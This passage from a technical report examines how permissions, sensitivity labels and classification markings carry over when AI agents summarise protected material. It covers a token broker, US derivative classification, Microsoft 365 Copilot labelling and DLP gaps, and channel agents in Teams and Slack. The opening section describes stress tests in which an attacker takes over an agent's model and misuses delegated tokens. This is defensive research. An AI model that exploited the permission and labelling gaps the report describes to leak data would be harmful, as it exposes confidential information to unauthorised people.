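They also timed the extra checks on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, adding agents raised the median check time from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled because some checks took much longer. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond, so speed isn't a strong reason not to check every request.

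Dantuluri and Sundi asked what an attacker could do after taking complete control of an agent's model. They ran LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three had built-in limits on delegated authority. They judged from MCP's specification that it had partial protection but did not narrow authority as it passed between agents. Their ratings are partly a matter of judgement, since MCP gets partial credit for revocation in one table and none in another.

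They then built a broker, a program outside the model that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each hand-over and checks every action. It blocked all four kinds of attack they tried and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could carry out an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared a single broad token.

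Most of that difference comes from the set-up, since the broad token allowed everything and the broker's tokens allowed only the sub-agent's task. The result shows that the broker enforces its limits, but not how much a real company would benefit. The tests didn't include a live model, and the researchers haven't released the broker's code. A stolen token worked if the attacker could present the identity of the agent it belonged to.

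### Why a valid token can still leak data

The broker can stop an agent from going beyond its task, but not from misusing access that the task requires. If Alice's agent has one valid token for reading files and another for sending mail, it can stay within the scopes of both and still send Bob the summary of documents A and B, which he shouldn't see.

A more precise token, such as a macaroon that allowed mail only to Carol, would block this message, but it would also stop the agent from telling Bob that a meeting has moved. To block only the summary, the mail server would need a record that the text came from A and B, and that only Alice and Carol may read both. A mail token issued before the agent opened either document can't contain that information.

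## United States classification rules: when a summary keeps its source's restrictions

The mail server could stop Alice's agent from sending Bob the summary only if it had a record of which documents the summary came from. US government rules require people to keep such a record for classified information. An official who summarises a Secret report must mark the summary Secret, cite the report and copy the date on which the report's classification ends. This is called derivative classification.

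President Obama issued the current rules in *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). A directive, 32 CFR Part 2001, *Classified National Security Information* (2010), explains how agencies must apply the order. Neither appears to have been replaced by December 2026. In July, the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still listed the order as the directive's legal basis, and in August the Air Force asked companies for software to manage classification under both, according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*.

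### What counts as derivative

The order has three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Only officials authorized in writing may decide that information needs one of these levels, a decision called original classification.

Anyone who uses classified information in a new document makes a derivative classification. The order defines this as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. The definition also includes marking the new text to match its source. Photocopying a report doesn't count because it creates no new material.

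The definition covers a summary that shares no words with its source, so it applies well to text written by a language model. Software that only searches for copied phrases would therefore miss many derivatives.

A person who summarises a classified document doesn't need the authority to classify information originally, but must respect the original decision.

### How the markings carry over

When a summary draws on one classified source, the writer copies the source's classification level and declassification date, and names the source on a "Derived From" line. The writer also gives their own name and position, or a personal identifier. If the source has no declassification date, the directive sets one 25 years after the source was written.

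With several sources, the writer attaches a list of them and uses the strictest value of each marking:

level of summary = highest level of any information in it

declassification date = latest date of any source

Suppose one source is Secret until 2035 and another is Confidential until 2041. A summary that uses classified information from both is Secret until 2041. This label is stricter than either source's, and it keeps the Secret information classified six years longer than the original does. This is a form of label creep, although the list of sources lets a later reviewer see where the two dates came from. Microsoft's label inheritance applies a similar highest-level rule to company documents.

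### Portion marking

A long report may contain only one classified fact, so the directive requires a separate mark on each portion, usually a paragraph: (U) for unclassified, (C) for Confidential, (S) for Secret and (TS) for Top Secret. The document as a whole takes the highest level marked on any portion.

Consider an invented memo about a harbour, which is Secret until 10 March 2035:

1. (U) The harbour will open a second pier in May.
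2. (C) Only four of its eight patrol boats are fit for service.
3. (S) Its radar cannot detect small boats at night.

The marking of a summary depends on which paragraphs it uses:

| Paragraphs used | Overall marking | Declassification date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclassified | None |
| 1 and 2 | Confidential | 10 March 2035 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Secret | 10 March 2035 |

An analyst who has read the whole memo, including the Secret paragraph, may still write an unclassified note about the pier, because the note's marking depends on what it contains, not on what the analyst has read. Costa and colleagues use a stricter rule, which would restrict the note because the Secret paragraph might have influenced it.

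The US rule makes sense for a person who can be held responsible for keeping the secret out of a summary. A language model given the whole memo might mention the radar anyway. A safer design would give the model only the (U) paragraphs, so that it couldn't reveal the others. This depends on correct portion marks, and even then unclassified facts can become classified when combined.

Summarising can also remove useful markings. If the analyst covers the pier and the radar in one paragraph, that paragraph is Secret, and a colleague who sees only the summary can't tell that the pier's opening date is unclassified. An automated summariser could avoid this by keeping information from different levels in separate paragraphs. Under the order, writers should already put classified information in a separate addendum, where practicable, if there is only a small amount of it.

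A document that has no portion marks because its agency has a waiver must carry a warning not to use it as a source for derivative classification.

### Who may lower the level

The analyst may leave the radar out of the summary, but may not describe its weakness and mark the description Confidential. Lowering the level of information is called downgrading. The order reserves it, along with declassification, for:

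- the official who made the original decision, if still in the same post;
- that official's successor;
- a supervisor of either;
- officials to whom the originating agency has delegated the power in writing.

Everyone in the first three groups must also have original classification authority. The Director of National Intelligence has a separate power over information about intelligence sources and methods.

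An analyst who thinks the level is wrong can challenge it in writing. The directive gives the agency 60 days to respond or to say when it will. If the agency does not respond within 120 days, the analyst may take the challenge to an appeals panel. The information stays classified in the meantime.

It isn't always clear whether a summary has left something out or downgraded it. A summary saying that the harbour "has some difficulty monitoring traffic at night" is less specific than the memo, but it may still reveal the weakness. Agencies publish classification guides that list which elements of a subject are classified and at what level. A guide might list the radar's existence as unclassified and its detection limits as Secret, but the writer still has to decide whether the vague sentence reveals a detection limit.

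### Originator control

To read a document marked Secret, a person needs a favourable security check, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information for their work. The first two are attributes that a computer can look up, as in attribute-based access control (ABAC). Need to know depends on the recipient and the task, so the Secret mark doesn't specify who may read the document, and the writer of a summary can't copy need to know from the source.

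An agency that receives classified information may usually pass it to another US agency whose staff meet these conditions. But under the order, the originating agency can require its prior consent by marking the document, usually as ORCON ("originator controlled"). This requirement covers extracting information from the document as well as forwarding it. If an analyst's summary draws on ORCON reports from three agencies, the analyst may need consent from all three before sending it to a fourth.

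In an emergency, an agency head may disclose even originator-controlled information to deal with an imminent threat to life, but must promptly report the disclosure to the originator.

The access controls common in the 1980s couldn't enforce ORCON. With an ordinary access control list (ACL), anyone who can read a document can copy it and choose new readers for the copy. Classification levels do follow the data, but they don't name individual readers. Richard Graubart proposed "propagated access control" in 1989 to close this gap, and Catherine McCollum and colleagues proposed "owner-retained access control" in 1990. The basic method works as follows:

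1. Each document has an access list that only its originator may change.
2. When a program reads the document, the list attaches to the program.
3. If the program reads a second document, only people on both lists remain.
4. Anything the program then writes gets the combined list.

If Alice's agent worked this way, it would have the list {Alice, Carol} after reading documents A and B, and so would its summary. Even though the agent wrote the summary for her, Alice couldn't add Bob unless the originator of document B agreed.

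These models give the same result as the reader-set rule, but they also specify who may change the set of readers. They are just as strict about harmless text. If the agent next wrote a lunch invitation, it could send the invitation only to Carol, unless it restarted without the documents in its memory.

### Judgement and over-classification

Anyone who applies derivative markings must train beforehand and again at least every two years. The training emphasizes avoiding over-classification, which means classifying information that doesn't need it or choosing too high a level. People who miss the training lose their authority to apply these markings until they complete it, unless they get a waiver. Agencies can also punish staff who negligently disclose classified information or knowingly over-classify it.

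Even so, over-classification is common. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*). In 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* still called over-classification "rampant". The institute campaigns for more openness, but the military has made a similar complaint. An official notice described high error rates and frequent over-classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

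Derivative classification can spread these mistakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that agencies made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. This ratio suggests that one excessive marking could be repeated in many later documents, but it is only approximate, because the agencies' data was so poor that the government stopped publishing the totals after that year.

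The order directs officials to choose the lower level when they have significant doubt about an original classification. The writer of a summary can't choose a lower level on that basis if the source is clearly marked. They can challenge the marking, but this takes far longer than copying it.

### What an automated summariser could replace

Software could do most of the clerical work of marking a summary. Given a list of the portions the summary used, it could easily find the highest classification level and the latest declassification date among them. If the sources were marked correctly, it would probably make fewer mistakes than a tired analyst. The directive already allows people to use an electronic classification tool to mark posts on classified blogs.

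A language model could also help with the judgement by matching each sentence of a summary to a source paragraph and comparing that sentence with a classification guide. It would be most useful for finding sentences that a person should check. Relying on it alone would be riskier, because missing a paraphrase could expose a secret and restricting too much would add to over-classification.

Software can't take over the legal responsibility under the current rules. The order requires an identifiable, trained person to apply derivative markings, and its sanctions apply to people and organisations. If an analyst uses AI to write a summary, the analyst is presumably still the derivative classifier. The analyst's review is a weak safeguard if they have to approve hundreds of summaries a day.

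AI systems could follow the directive's rule for database queries. If a system can determine a result's actual classification, it must display that classification. If it can't, the result defaults to the highest level in the database, with a warning that nobody may use it as a source for derivative classification. Under this rule, if an AI system couldn't trace its answers, a harmless answer from a Secret database would be marked Secret. The excessive marking wouldn't spread to later documents, because staff would have to return to the original records before writing anything based on the answer.

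In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, issued *ISOO Notice 2026-01*. The notice confirms that all existing rules apply to classified information on AI systems. It also prohibits staff from entering such information into systems that are connected to the internet or to environments not accredited for it. A summary written by an approved AI system therefore needs the same markings as one written by a person. The notice doesn't explain how to mark AI-generated text or who is responsible if the markings are wrong.

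The Pentagon plans to automate more of the process. Lawrence reports that an October 2026 memo ordered a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. A summariser could then check each sentence against up-to-date guidance, even if officials still made all the decisions.

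Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling. He thought most information wasn't sensitive enough for a mistake to be a serious worry, but warned that AI might misclassify information faster than people do. The Public Interest Declassification Board (2024), a government advisory body, hosts slides from a 2024 presentation on its blog. The slides propose automating some decisions about what must stay classified, but say others "will always require human review", with algorithms supplying the context reviewers need.

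## Microsoft 365 Copilot: what it may read and how its output is labelled

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Employees use it to search their company's documents, emails and chats, and to write new text from what it finds. What it can read depends on the user's permissions, any encryption, and company rules that block it from reading content with certain labels. Copilot automatically labels many of the files it writes, whereas an analyst who summarises a classified report has to copy the markings by hand.

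### What Copilot can find

Every prompt runs in what Microsoft calls the "security context" of the person who wrote it. If Alice asks about a merger, Copilot answers only from items she has permission to open. Like a ServiceNow agent with all of its user's roles, Copilot can reach everything Alice can, whatever she asked it to do.

Copilot can also use a file that Alice has open in an Office app, even if the file is on a USB stick or a network drive. Microsoft calls this "data in use".

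### The right to copy text

Companies protect documents with sensitivity labels, such as "General" or "Highly Confidential", which they define in Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for protecting data. A label may only add a footer, or it may also encrypt the file and specify who can open it and what they can do with it. Unlike a folder's access control list (ACL), this protection stays with the content when someone emails the file or saves it elsewhere.

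The encryption grants separate rights, including VIEW, which lets a person open the file, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy text from it. Copilot needs the user to have both. If Alice has only VIEW, Copilot can give her a link to the file but won't summarise it, and she can't use Copilot in the app while the file is open.

EXTRACT is much older than Copilot, but it works well for controlling summaries because a summary takes information out of a protected file, much as copying a paragraph does. The right separates permission to read a source from permission to make derived content from it, which an ordinary ACL doesn't do. It doesn't stop Alice from reading the file and writing a summary herself.

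Whether Alice has EXTRACT often depends on a setting that someone chose for other reasons. According to Microsoft, the "Editor" permission level and the "Encrypt-Only" email setting include it, but "Do Not Forward" doesn't. A company that removes EXTRACT from its board papers to keep Copilot out will also stop directors from copying a paragraph into their notes. Whoever encrypts an item keeps every right over it, so Copilot can always summarise files for Alice that she encrypted herself.

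The check also has gaps. If a colleague adds their own restrictions to a document labelled "General", and that label doesn't apply encryption, Copilot Chat can return the document's text to Alice even if those restrictions deny her EXTRACT. Copilot in the Edge browser can use an encrypted document in the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the company has set up data loss prevention there. Some SharePoint libraries forbid copying, but that setting takes effect only when someone downloads a file, so Copilot can still summarise the stored version.

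### Excluding items by label

Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data and stops it from going where a company doesn't want it. In Purview, an administrator can write a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing files and emails with particular labels. Microsoft gives the example of a company that excludes everything labelled "Personal" or "Highly Confidential" from Copilot's summaries.

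Such a rule doesn't change who can open a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can read a library of board papers because someone added a project group to it three years ago. Without a DLP rule, Copilot will summarise the papers for the analyst. With one, it won't, but the analyst can still open them. For stored items, leaving aside the exceptions, this gives:

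what Copilot can summarise = what the user may view ∩ what the user may copy from ∩ what no DLP rule excludes

The last term limits the assistant itself, as a role mask does in ServiceNow, but it works by label instead of by role.

Copilot can still cite an excluded item as a source. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Such a citation helps people who need the email and are allowed to open it. But a file's title can be sensitive too. An employee who sees "Redundancies, Leeds office" in a citation could infer that job cuts are planned there without reading a summary.

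Copilot also shows a message when a rule has kept content out of an answer. According to Redmond's *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (2026), since autumn 2026 companies have been able to choose where the link in that message leads. The link could go to a page that explains the policy or names someone to ask.

Bertram compares DLP rules with three other ways to keep Copilot away from a file's contents:

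| Control | Effect on Copilot | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| DLP rule | Can't process the file | None outside Copilot |
| Encryption without EXTRACT | Can't summarise the file | People can't copy text from it either |
| Label setting that blocks content analysis | Can't use the file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint or Outlook, but can in Teams and Copilot Chat | Text prediction and label suggestions also stop working |
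| Double Key Encryption | Can't open the file | The company has to run its own key service |

A DLP rule is the least disruptive choice, but Microsoft says it doesn't apply to calendar invitations or to emails sent before 2025. It also doesn't scan files a user uploads directly into a prompt, and it can be four hours before a change to a rule takes effect.

Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that these rules would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored. Previously, Copilot's supporting service looked up a file's label through its online address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Now the Office app supplies the label directly. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June 2026 as the revised date for completing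 the change. Microsoft's main page on the rules is out of date for Office files, as it still says the rules cover only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services.

A rule based on labels also can't exclude an unlabelled file. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to address this in January 2027 for Copilot Cowork, a version of Copilot for longer tasks. The new control would exclude files and emails Purview has already identified as sensitive, even if they have no label.

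### Old permissions and fast search

In a TikTok comedy sketch from December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job to end in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security researchers regard the risk of such a leak as real.

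This problem, called oversharing, can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a manager shares a SharePoint site with the whole company because colleagues keep asking for access. Two years later, someone saves a restructuring plan there. Another employee, Brenda, has permission to open the plan but doesn't know it exists. When she asks Copilot about next quarter, it may use the plan in its answer because the plan is highly relevant and she has access to it.

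Before AI search, many such files were protected because finding them took effort. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that companies built their permission systems assuming that friction would deter curious people, but that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. Zenity sells software that monitors agents, and John's article gives no details of those cases. Bargury's explanation is still plausible, because Copilot can answer from a file that a user was given access to by accident, even if the user wasn't looking for anything improper.

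Two vendors of tools for managing Microsoft 365 have surveyed companies about this. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports the results from Syskit, which questioned 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees:

- 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data.
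- 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying such tools.
- 41% had SharePoint sites that all staff could open without restriction.
- 33% had files shared with "Everyone".
- 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

An agent with its deployer's permissions can become a confused deputy if other people use it. Copilot avoids this by using the permissions of the person who asks.

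Syskit also found that 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access their sensitive data, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour. More than half would need at least a day. This is better evidence of a problem than the survey's headline figure on security incidents. Although 90% of organisations had experienced or suspected an incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access, only 39% had confirmed one.

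The other vendor, CoreView, found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment, according to *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026). Of those, 73%, or about half of all the organisations surveyed, said they were worried that AI could surface confidential internal information. The result doesn't contradict Syskit's, since a company can delay Copilot and deploy it later. Both firms benefit if companies worry about permissions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

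The best remedy is to correct the permissions, because that also stops people from finding the files by hand. But this can take a long time in a company with years of old sharing links. In the meantime, an administrator can use Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros explains. A DLP rule is less useful because a forgotten file probably doesn't have the right label, and may not have one at all.

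### The fault in early 2026

In January and February 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that DLP rules should have excluded. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. It affected emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, and other folders appear to have been unaffected.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros says customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The Stack, a technology news site, was unsure whether that was the date of the first reports or of an update that broke the rules. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. It had identified an error in its code and started to deploy a fix within three hours of first logging the problem. The fix took much longer to reach everyone, and Microsoft was still monitoring it on 19 February. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros ran the "Project Bunny" test, the fix had already arrived and the rule worked.

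Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It added that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot hadn't behaved as intended.

The first claim is probably correct, because the emails were in the user's own folders, the user had written them, and Copilot was working with the user's permissions. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could also read whole threads in those folders, which would include messages from other people. But the user would normally have been able to read those messages too.

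However, this doesn't answer the complaint. Permissions already stop Copilot from showing Alice an email that she can't open. A company writes a DLP rule for the emails that she *can* open, to stop Copilot from processing them or putting their contents into new text. For several weeks the rule failed to do this for two folders, so the policies were intact only in the sense that nobody had changed their settings.

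The company had no second safeguard for many of these emails. Whoever encrypts an item keeps every right over it, including EXTRACT, so Copilot could still have summarised an email for the person who had encrypted and sent it, even if that right had been withheld from other people.

The summaries were also new copies of confidential information. Alice could have pasted one into a report for people who had never received the email. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, Copilot also stores prompts and answers in encrypted form, with citations to the information it used, and administrators can search them. There is no public evidence that a summary reached the wrong person, but Microsoft didn't answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations.

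The fault was therefore a serious control failure, even if it did little harm. Confidential emails routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft 365 for IT Pros considers that folder an easy and obvious one to test. It also calls for Microsoft to explain whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. If it had always existed, the rule would never have worked for those folders.

### How a new file gets its label

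In an example from Microsoft, Alice asks Copilot to draft a proposal from a financial analysis labelled "Highly Confidential" and a market brief labelled "Confidential". The proposal gets the "Highly Confidential" label and its encryption, so only people with permission under that label can open it.

Copilot makes the choice by comparing numbers. Administrators give each label a priority, and the highest one wins:

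label of the new file = highest-priority label among its sources

If the file already has a label, Copilot replaces it only with one of higher priority. It does this even if a person chose the existing label, whereas Purview's other automatic labelling doesn't replace labels chosen by hand. A file's label can therefore rise in priority as Copilot adds material from new sources.

Sometimes Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the destination file is read-only or the company hasn't made that label available to the user. Microsoft says Copilot doesn't add the text in these cases. This is the right default, because adding the text without its label would remove the protection.

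New content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook inherits a sensitivity label from its sources, as do files that Copilot Cowork creates in those apps. Copilot Chat shows the highest-priority label among an answer's sources, along with each cited item's own label. Microsoft's *View sensitivity labels in agent responses (preview)* describes a similar feature for agents that companies build with Copilot Studio. Readers can see from the displayed label that they should be careful with an answer, but displaying the label doesn't encrypt the answer.

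Microsoft's pages conflict on how labels work with Copilot in Outlook and Teams. According to the older training page, *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, users should choose a label themselves for emails written with Copilot, and Copilot's replies in Teams follow the label of the meeting or chat. In the newer, more detailed pages, automatic label inheritance includes Outlook, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels on Teams meetings and chats.

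According to Microsoft, the user can always replace the inherited label, and can remove it altogether unless the company makes labels mandatory. Even with mandatory labelling, Alice can change "Highly Confidential" to "General". She can do this because she asked for the summary, whereas under the US classification rules only the official responsible for the original decision and a few others could declassify the information.

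Alice may have more rights over the summary than over its sources. Microsoft treats whoever encrypts an item as its owner and gives them every usage right. If this also applies when Copilot adds an encrypting label to Alice's new file, she becomes the owner of a summary of documents she could only read and copy from.

Letting people correct labels can prevent needless restrictions. For example, a proposal that uses only the title of the confidential analysis would stay restricted without an override. A safer compromise would be to let Alice raise a label freely but require the source owner's approval to lower it. That would slow people down, and companies would need to record who owns each source.

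### Where the restriction gets lost

Copilot can pass on a label only if it recognises one on the source. Microsoft and its overview of Purview for Copilot document several cases in which inheritance doesn't work or doesn't last:

| Restriction | What happens to new content |
|---|---|
| Label on a whole team, site or group | The items inside don't inherit it, so neither does a summary of them |
| Label on a Teams chat or meeting | Copilot doesn't recognise it, and the company can't prevent copying |
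| Label or encryption on data from an external connector | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise it |
| Encryption with permissions that a user chose | Inheritance doesn't work, and Copilot can't put the text in a new file |
| Inherited label on a new file | The user can replace it, and can often remove it |

The first gap is that labelling a team doesn't label its messages. Suppose a company creates a team for an acquisition and labels it "Confidential". If Alice asks Copilot to summarise a week of messages from one of the team's channels, the summary won't show a label. If she saves it as an unlabelled document, a DLP rule that excludes "Confidential" items won't match it. Copilot can then use the document to answer a colleague who can open it, and that answer won't have a label either.

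Labelling a team doesn't label everything in it, though administrators may assume it does. They can protect the team's files by labelling each one, but they can't protect its chats this way, because Copilot doesn't recognise chat labels.

The gap for external connectors is limited because most of the data they let Copilot search, which is held outside Microsoft 365, doesn't have Microsoft's labels or encryption. Microsoft names one exception, data from Power BI, its software for business reports. A concerned administrator can disconnect the data source.

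With user-chosen encryption, an employee can choose exactly who may read a file, which is close to giving it a reader set. But Copilot can't copy those permissions to a new file, so it doesn't add the encrypted file's text to one. This protects the information but makes Copilot less useful for these files.

A label on a meeting invitation covers its text but not its date, time or recipients. If Alice asks what meetings she has on Monday, Copilot's answer has no label, even if one is with a colleague and two redundancy lawyers.

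Microsoft's guidance for administrators, *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content*, warns that agents become "a label-stripping mechanism" if labels don't persist. It tells companies to check that labels survive when an agent processes a document. A company could do this by asking an agent to summarise labelled test files from each kind of source, then checking the labels on the summaries.

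### Why a priority order isn't enough

Even when label inheritance works as designed, people who shouldn't read the new file may still be able to open it. In the earlier example, only Alice and Carol should read Alice's summary of documents A and B. Suppose both documents have the label "Confidential\Anyone (unrestricted)", an example from Microsoft that only adds a footer. The summary will have the same label and footer. If Alice sends it to Bob, he can open it even though he isn't on document B's ACL, because Copilot's labelling doesn't copy the source documents' ACLs.

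A company could try to fix this by creating an encrypted label for each department. Suppose it creates two:

- "HR Only" admits Alice and Erin, who works in HR.
- "Legal Only" admits Alice and Frank, a lawyer with no access to HR files.

Alice is an employment lawyer and works with both departments. She asks Copilot in Word to summarise an HR file about an employee's dismissal and a legal memo about the same case. Both labels allow her to copy text, so Copilot can use both documents. "Legal Only" has the higher priority, so the summary gets that label.

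Frank can now read what the HR file says about the employee, provided he gets hold of the summary. That could easily happen if Alice saves it in the legal department's folder. The "Legal Only" encryption lets him open the summary, even though he couldn't have opened the HR file itself.

Reversing the priorities only changes who sees too much:

| Rule | Who can open the summary |
|---|---|
| "Legal Only" has priority | Alice and Frank |
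| "HR Only" has priority | Alice and Erin |
| Intersection of the reader sets | Alice |

If "HR Only" takes precedence, Erin can read the legal advice. Neither order gives the correct result, because only Alice may read both sources, while Frank may read only one and Erin only the other.

More generally, let R(L) be the set of people whom a label L admits. If the sources have labels L₁ to Lₙ, and T is the one with the highest priority, then:

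R(L₁) ∩ … ∩ R(Lₙ) ⊆ R(T)

The priority rule therefore admits everyone the intersection would, and sometimes more people. The two rules agree only if everyone whom T admits may also read all the other sources. This is usually true of labels such as "Confidential" and "Highly Confidential", where a smaller group within the company can read the more sensitive material, but it often isn't true of department labels.

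Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* says that Copilot applies "the most restrictive label" from its sources. Microsoft's overview qualifies this, saying that a higher priority "usually" means more restrictive permissions. In Alice's case, neither label is more restrictive than the other, so the software chooses between them using the priority number that an administrator gave each one.

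The company could add a third label, "HR and Legal", that gives access only to Alice. But Copilot chooses from the labels on the sources, so it wouldn't select this one by itself. Alice would have to apply it to the document before asking for the summary. If the company has given the label the highest priority, Copilot won't replace it.

This works for two departments but quickly becomes impractical. With *n* departments, a company may need a separate label for every combination of two or more:

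2ⁿ − n − 1

That is 26 extra labels for five departments and 1,013 for ten. Employees would also have to pick the right one each time.

Alternatively, the company could use a DLP rule to keep "HR Only" files out of Copilot. Frank would then learn nothing from them through a summary, but Erin couldn't use Copilot on her own department's files. A more precise rule would only block Copilot from combining sources whose labels give access to different groups. Better still, Copilot could work out who can open all the sources and encrypt the new file for only those people. Purview can already encrypt a file for a list of people that a user chooses, so the main missing step is to generate the list from the sources.

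The calculation would need to include ACLs as well as labels, or Bob could still read Alice's summary of documents A and B. The calculation would also make label creep more visible, and Alice would probably ask for an easy way to override the result.

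## Channel Agent in Teams and Claude Tag in Slack: one answer read by many people

When Alice asks Copilot a question in her own chat, only she reads the answer, so checking her permissions is enough until she shares it. In a shared channel, everyone can read the answer as soon as the agent posts it. Microsoft's Channel Agent in Teams uses the access of whoever asks, while Anthropic's Claude Tag in Slack mostly uses accounts that an administrator has attached to the channel. Neither checks whether everyone in the channel is allowed to read the answer's sources.

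### Channel Agent: the access of whoever asks

Channel Agent answers questions and writes reports from a channel's files, messages and meetings. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a channel, and its folder contains an encrypted file that only Alice and Carol may open. If Bob asks for a summary of the file, the agent won't give him one. If Alice asks, the agent confirms that she has the right to copy text (EXTRACT) and posts the summary where Bob can read it.

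Microsoft warns in its guidance that the agent could summarise items that some people in the channel don't have permission to open. The person asking also gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off.

The warning leaves the decision to Alice, who would have to know which files the agent will use and who can open each one. She might know this for one file and three people, but is unlikely to when she asks "Where are we with the merger?" in a channel of sixty. Team members can normally open the channel's files anyway, so the problem mainly concerns files with their own restrictions.

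Channel Agent also lacks some protections that Copilot has. A DLP rule can't keep it from summarising files with a particular label. Companies can't stop people from copying its answers, or stop an agent in another channel from using them. The answer displays the highest-priority label among its sources, but the label doesn't stop Bob from reading the answer.

Channel Agent also doesn't support information barriers, which are rules that keep certain groups in a company from communicating. A bank might use them to separate the staff who advise on mergers from those who trade shares. Microsoft warns that the agent might return information that crosses these barriers, so a bank that relies on them has good reason to turn it off.

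Licences don't limit who can read the agent's answers either. Office 365 IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) reports that members without a Copilot licence can't question the agent but can read its answers to other people. In March, Microsoft (2026) announced that users would also be able to enlarge the audience by asking the agent to add someone to the channel. The agent can read the channel's member list to do this, but an audience check would also need each member's permissions on the sources.

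### Claude Tag: accounts that belong to the channel

Anthropic announced Claude Tag on 23 June (*Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026), and it was still in public beta in early December. Anyone in a channel can give Claude a task by tagging it, and colleagues can continue the task in the same thread.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for not using the asker's permissions. The agent may act long after the asker has logged off, for example on a schedule. Several people may also steer one task, and no single person's permissions would always be right. Claude therefore has its own account in each system it uses.

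An administrator groups the credentials for these accounts into a bundle, which can also include code repositories, permitted web domains and instructions. The administrator then attaches the bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. Anthropic calls these three levels scopes, meaning the places where access applies, whereas an OAuth scope is a kind of access.

Each level adds to the one above it:

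access in a channel = Slack's bundles ∪ the workspace's bundles ∪ the channel's bundles

A ServiceNow role mask can only remove access, whereas a channel's bundle normally adds it. The main exception is when two bundles have credentials for the same service. Claude then uses the credential from the narrower scope, and Anthropic says Claude doesn't try the other if the service rejects it. An administrator could therefore give most channels a key that can only read the company's data warehouse, and give the data team's private channel a key that can also write to it.

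A connection to a service such as Google Drive uses the account of the administrator who set it up, and its credential gives access to everything that account can access. If the administrator used their everyday account, everyone in the channel can ask Claude about the administrator's files. Anthropic advises companies to limit what the account itself can access, for example by sharing only the relevant folders with a dedicated Google account.

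In a private one-to-one conversation, Claude uses the person's own Claude account and its connected tools, so it can reach only what that person can. If the person hasn't connected a Claude account, Claude uses bundles instead. In a group message, it uses the bundles for the workspace and for all of Slack. Anthropic suggests one-to-one messages for personal tasks and for data that people would rather access under their own identity.

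### How joining a channel becomes an access right

Suppose an administrator gives a public channel a bundle that can read document B. Bob isn't on B's ACL, but he can join the channel and ask Claude what is in B. Anthropic's documentation warns administrators that "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control" for whatever the bundle grants, and tells them to keep powerful credentials in private channels.

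The user's own access, the first term in the usual formula for effective access, no longer counts. This resembles a ServiceNow workflow that runs as an AI user, and it carries the same confused-deputy risk. Anthropic openly accepts this and calls the arrangement "unusual" but necessary for agents that work on their own and for many people at once.

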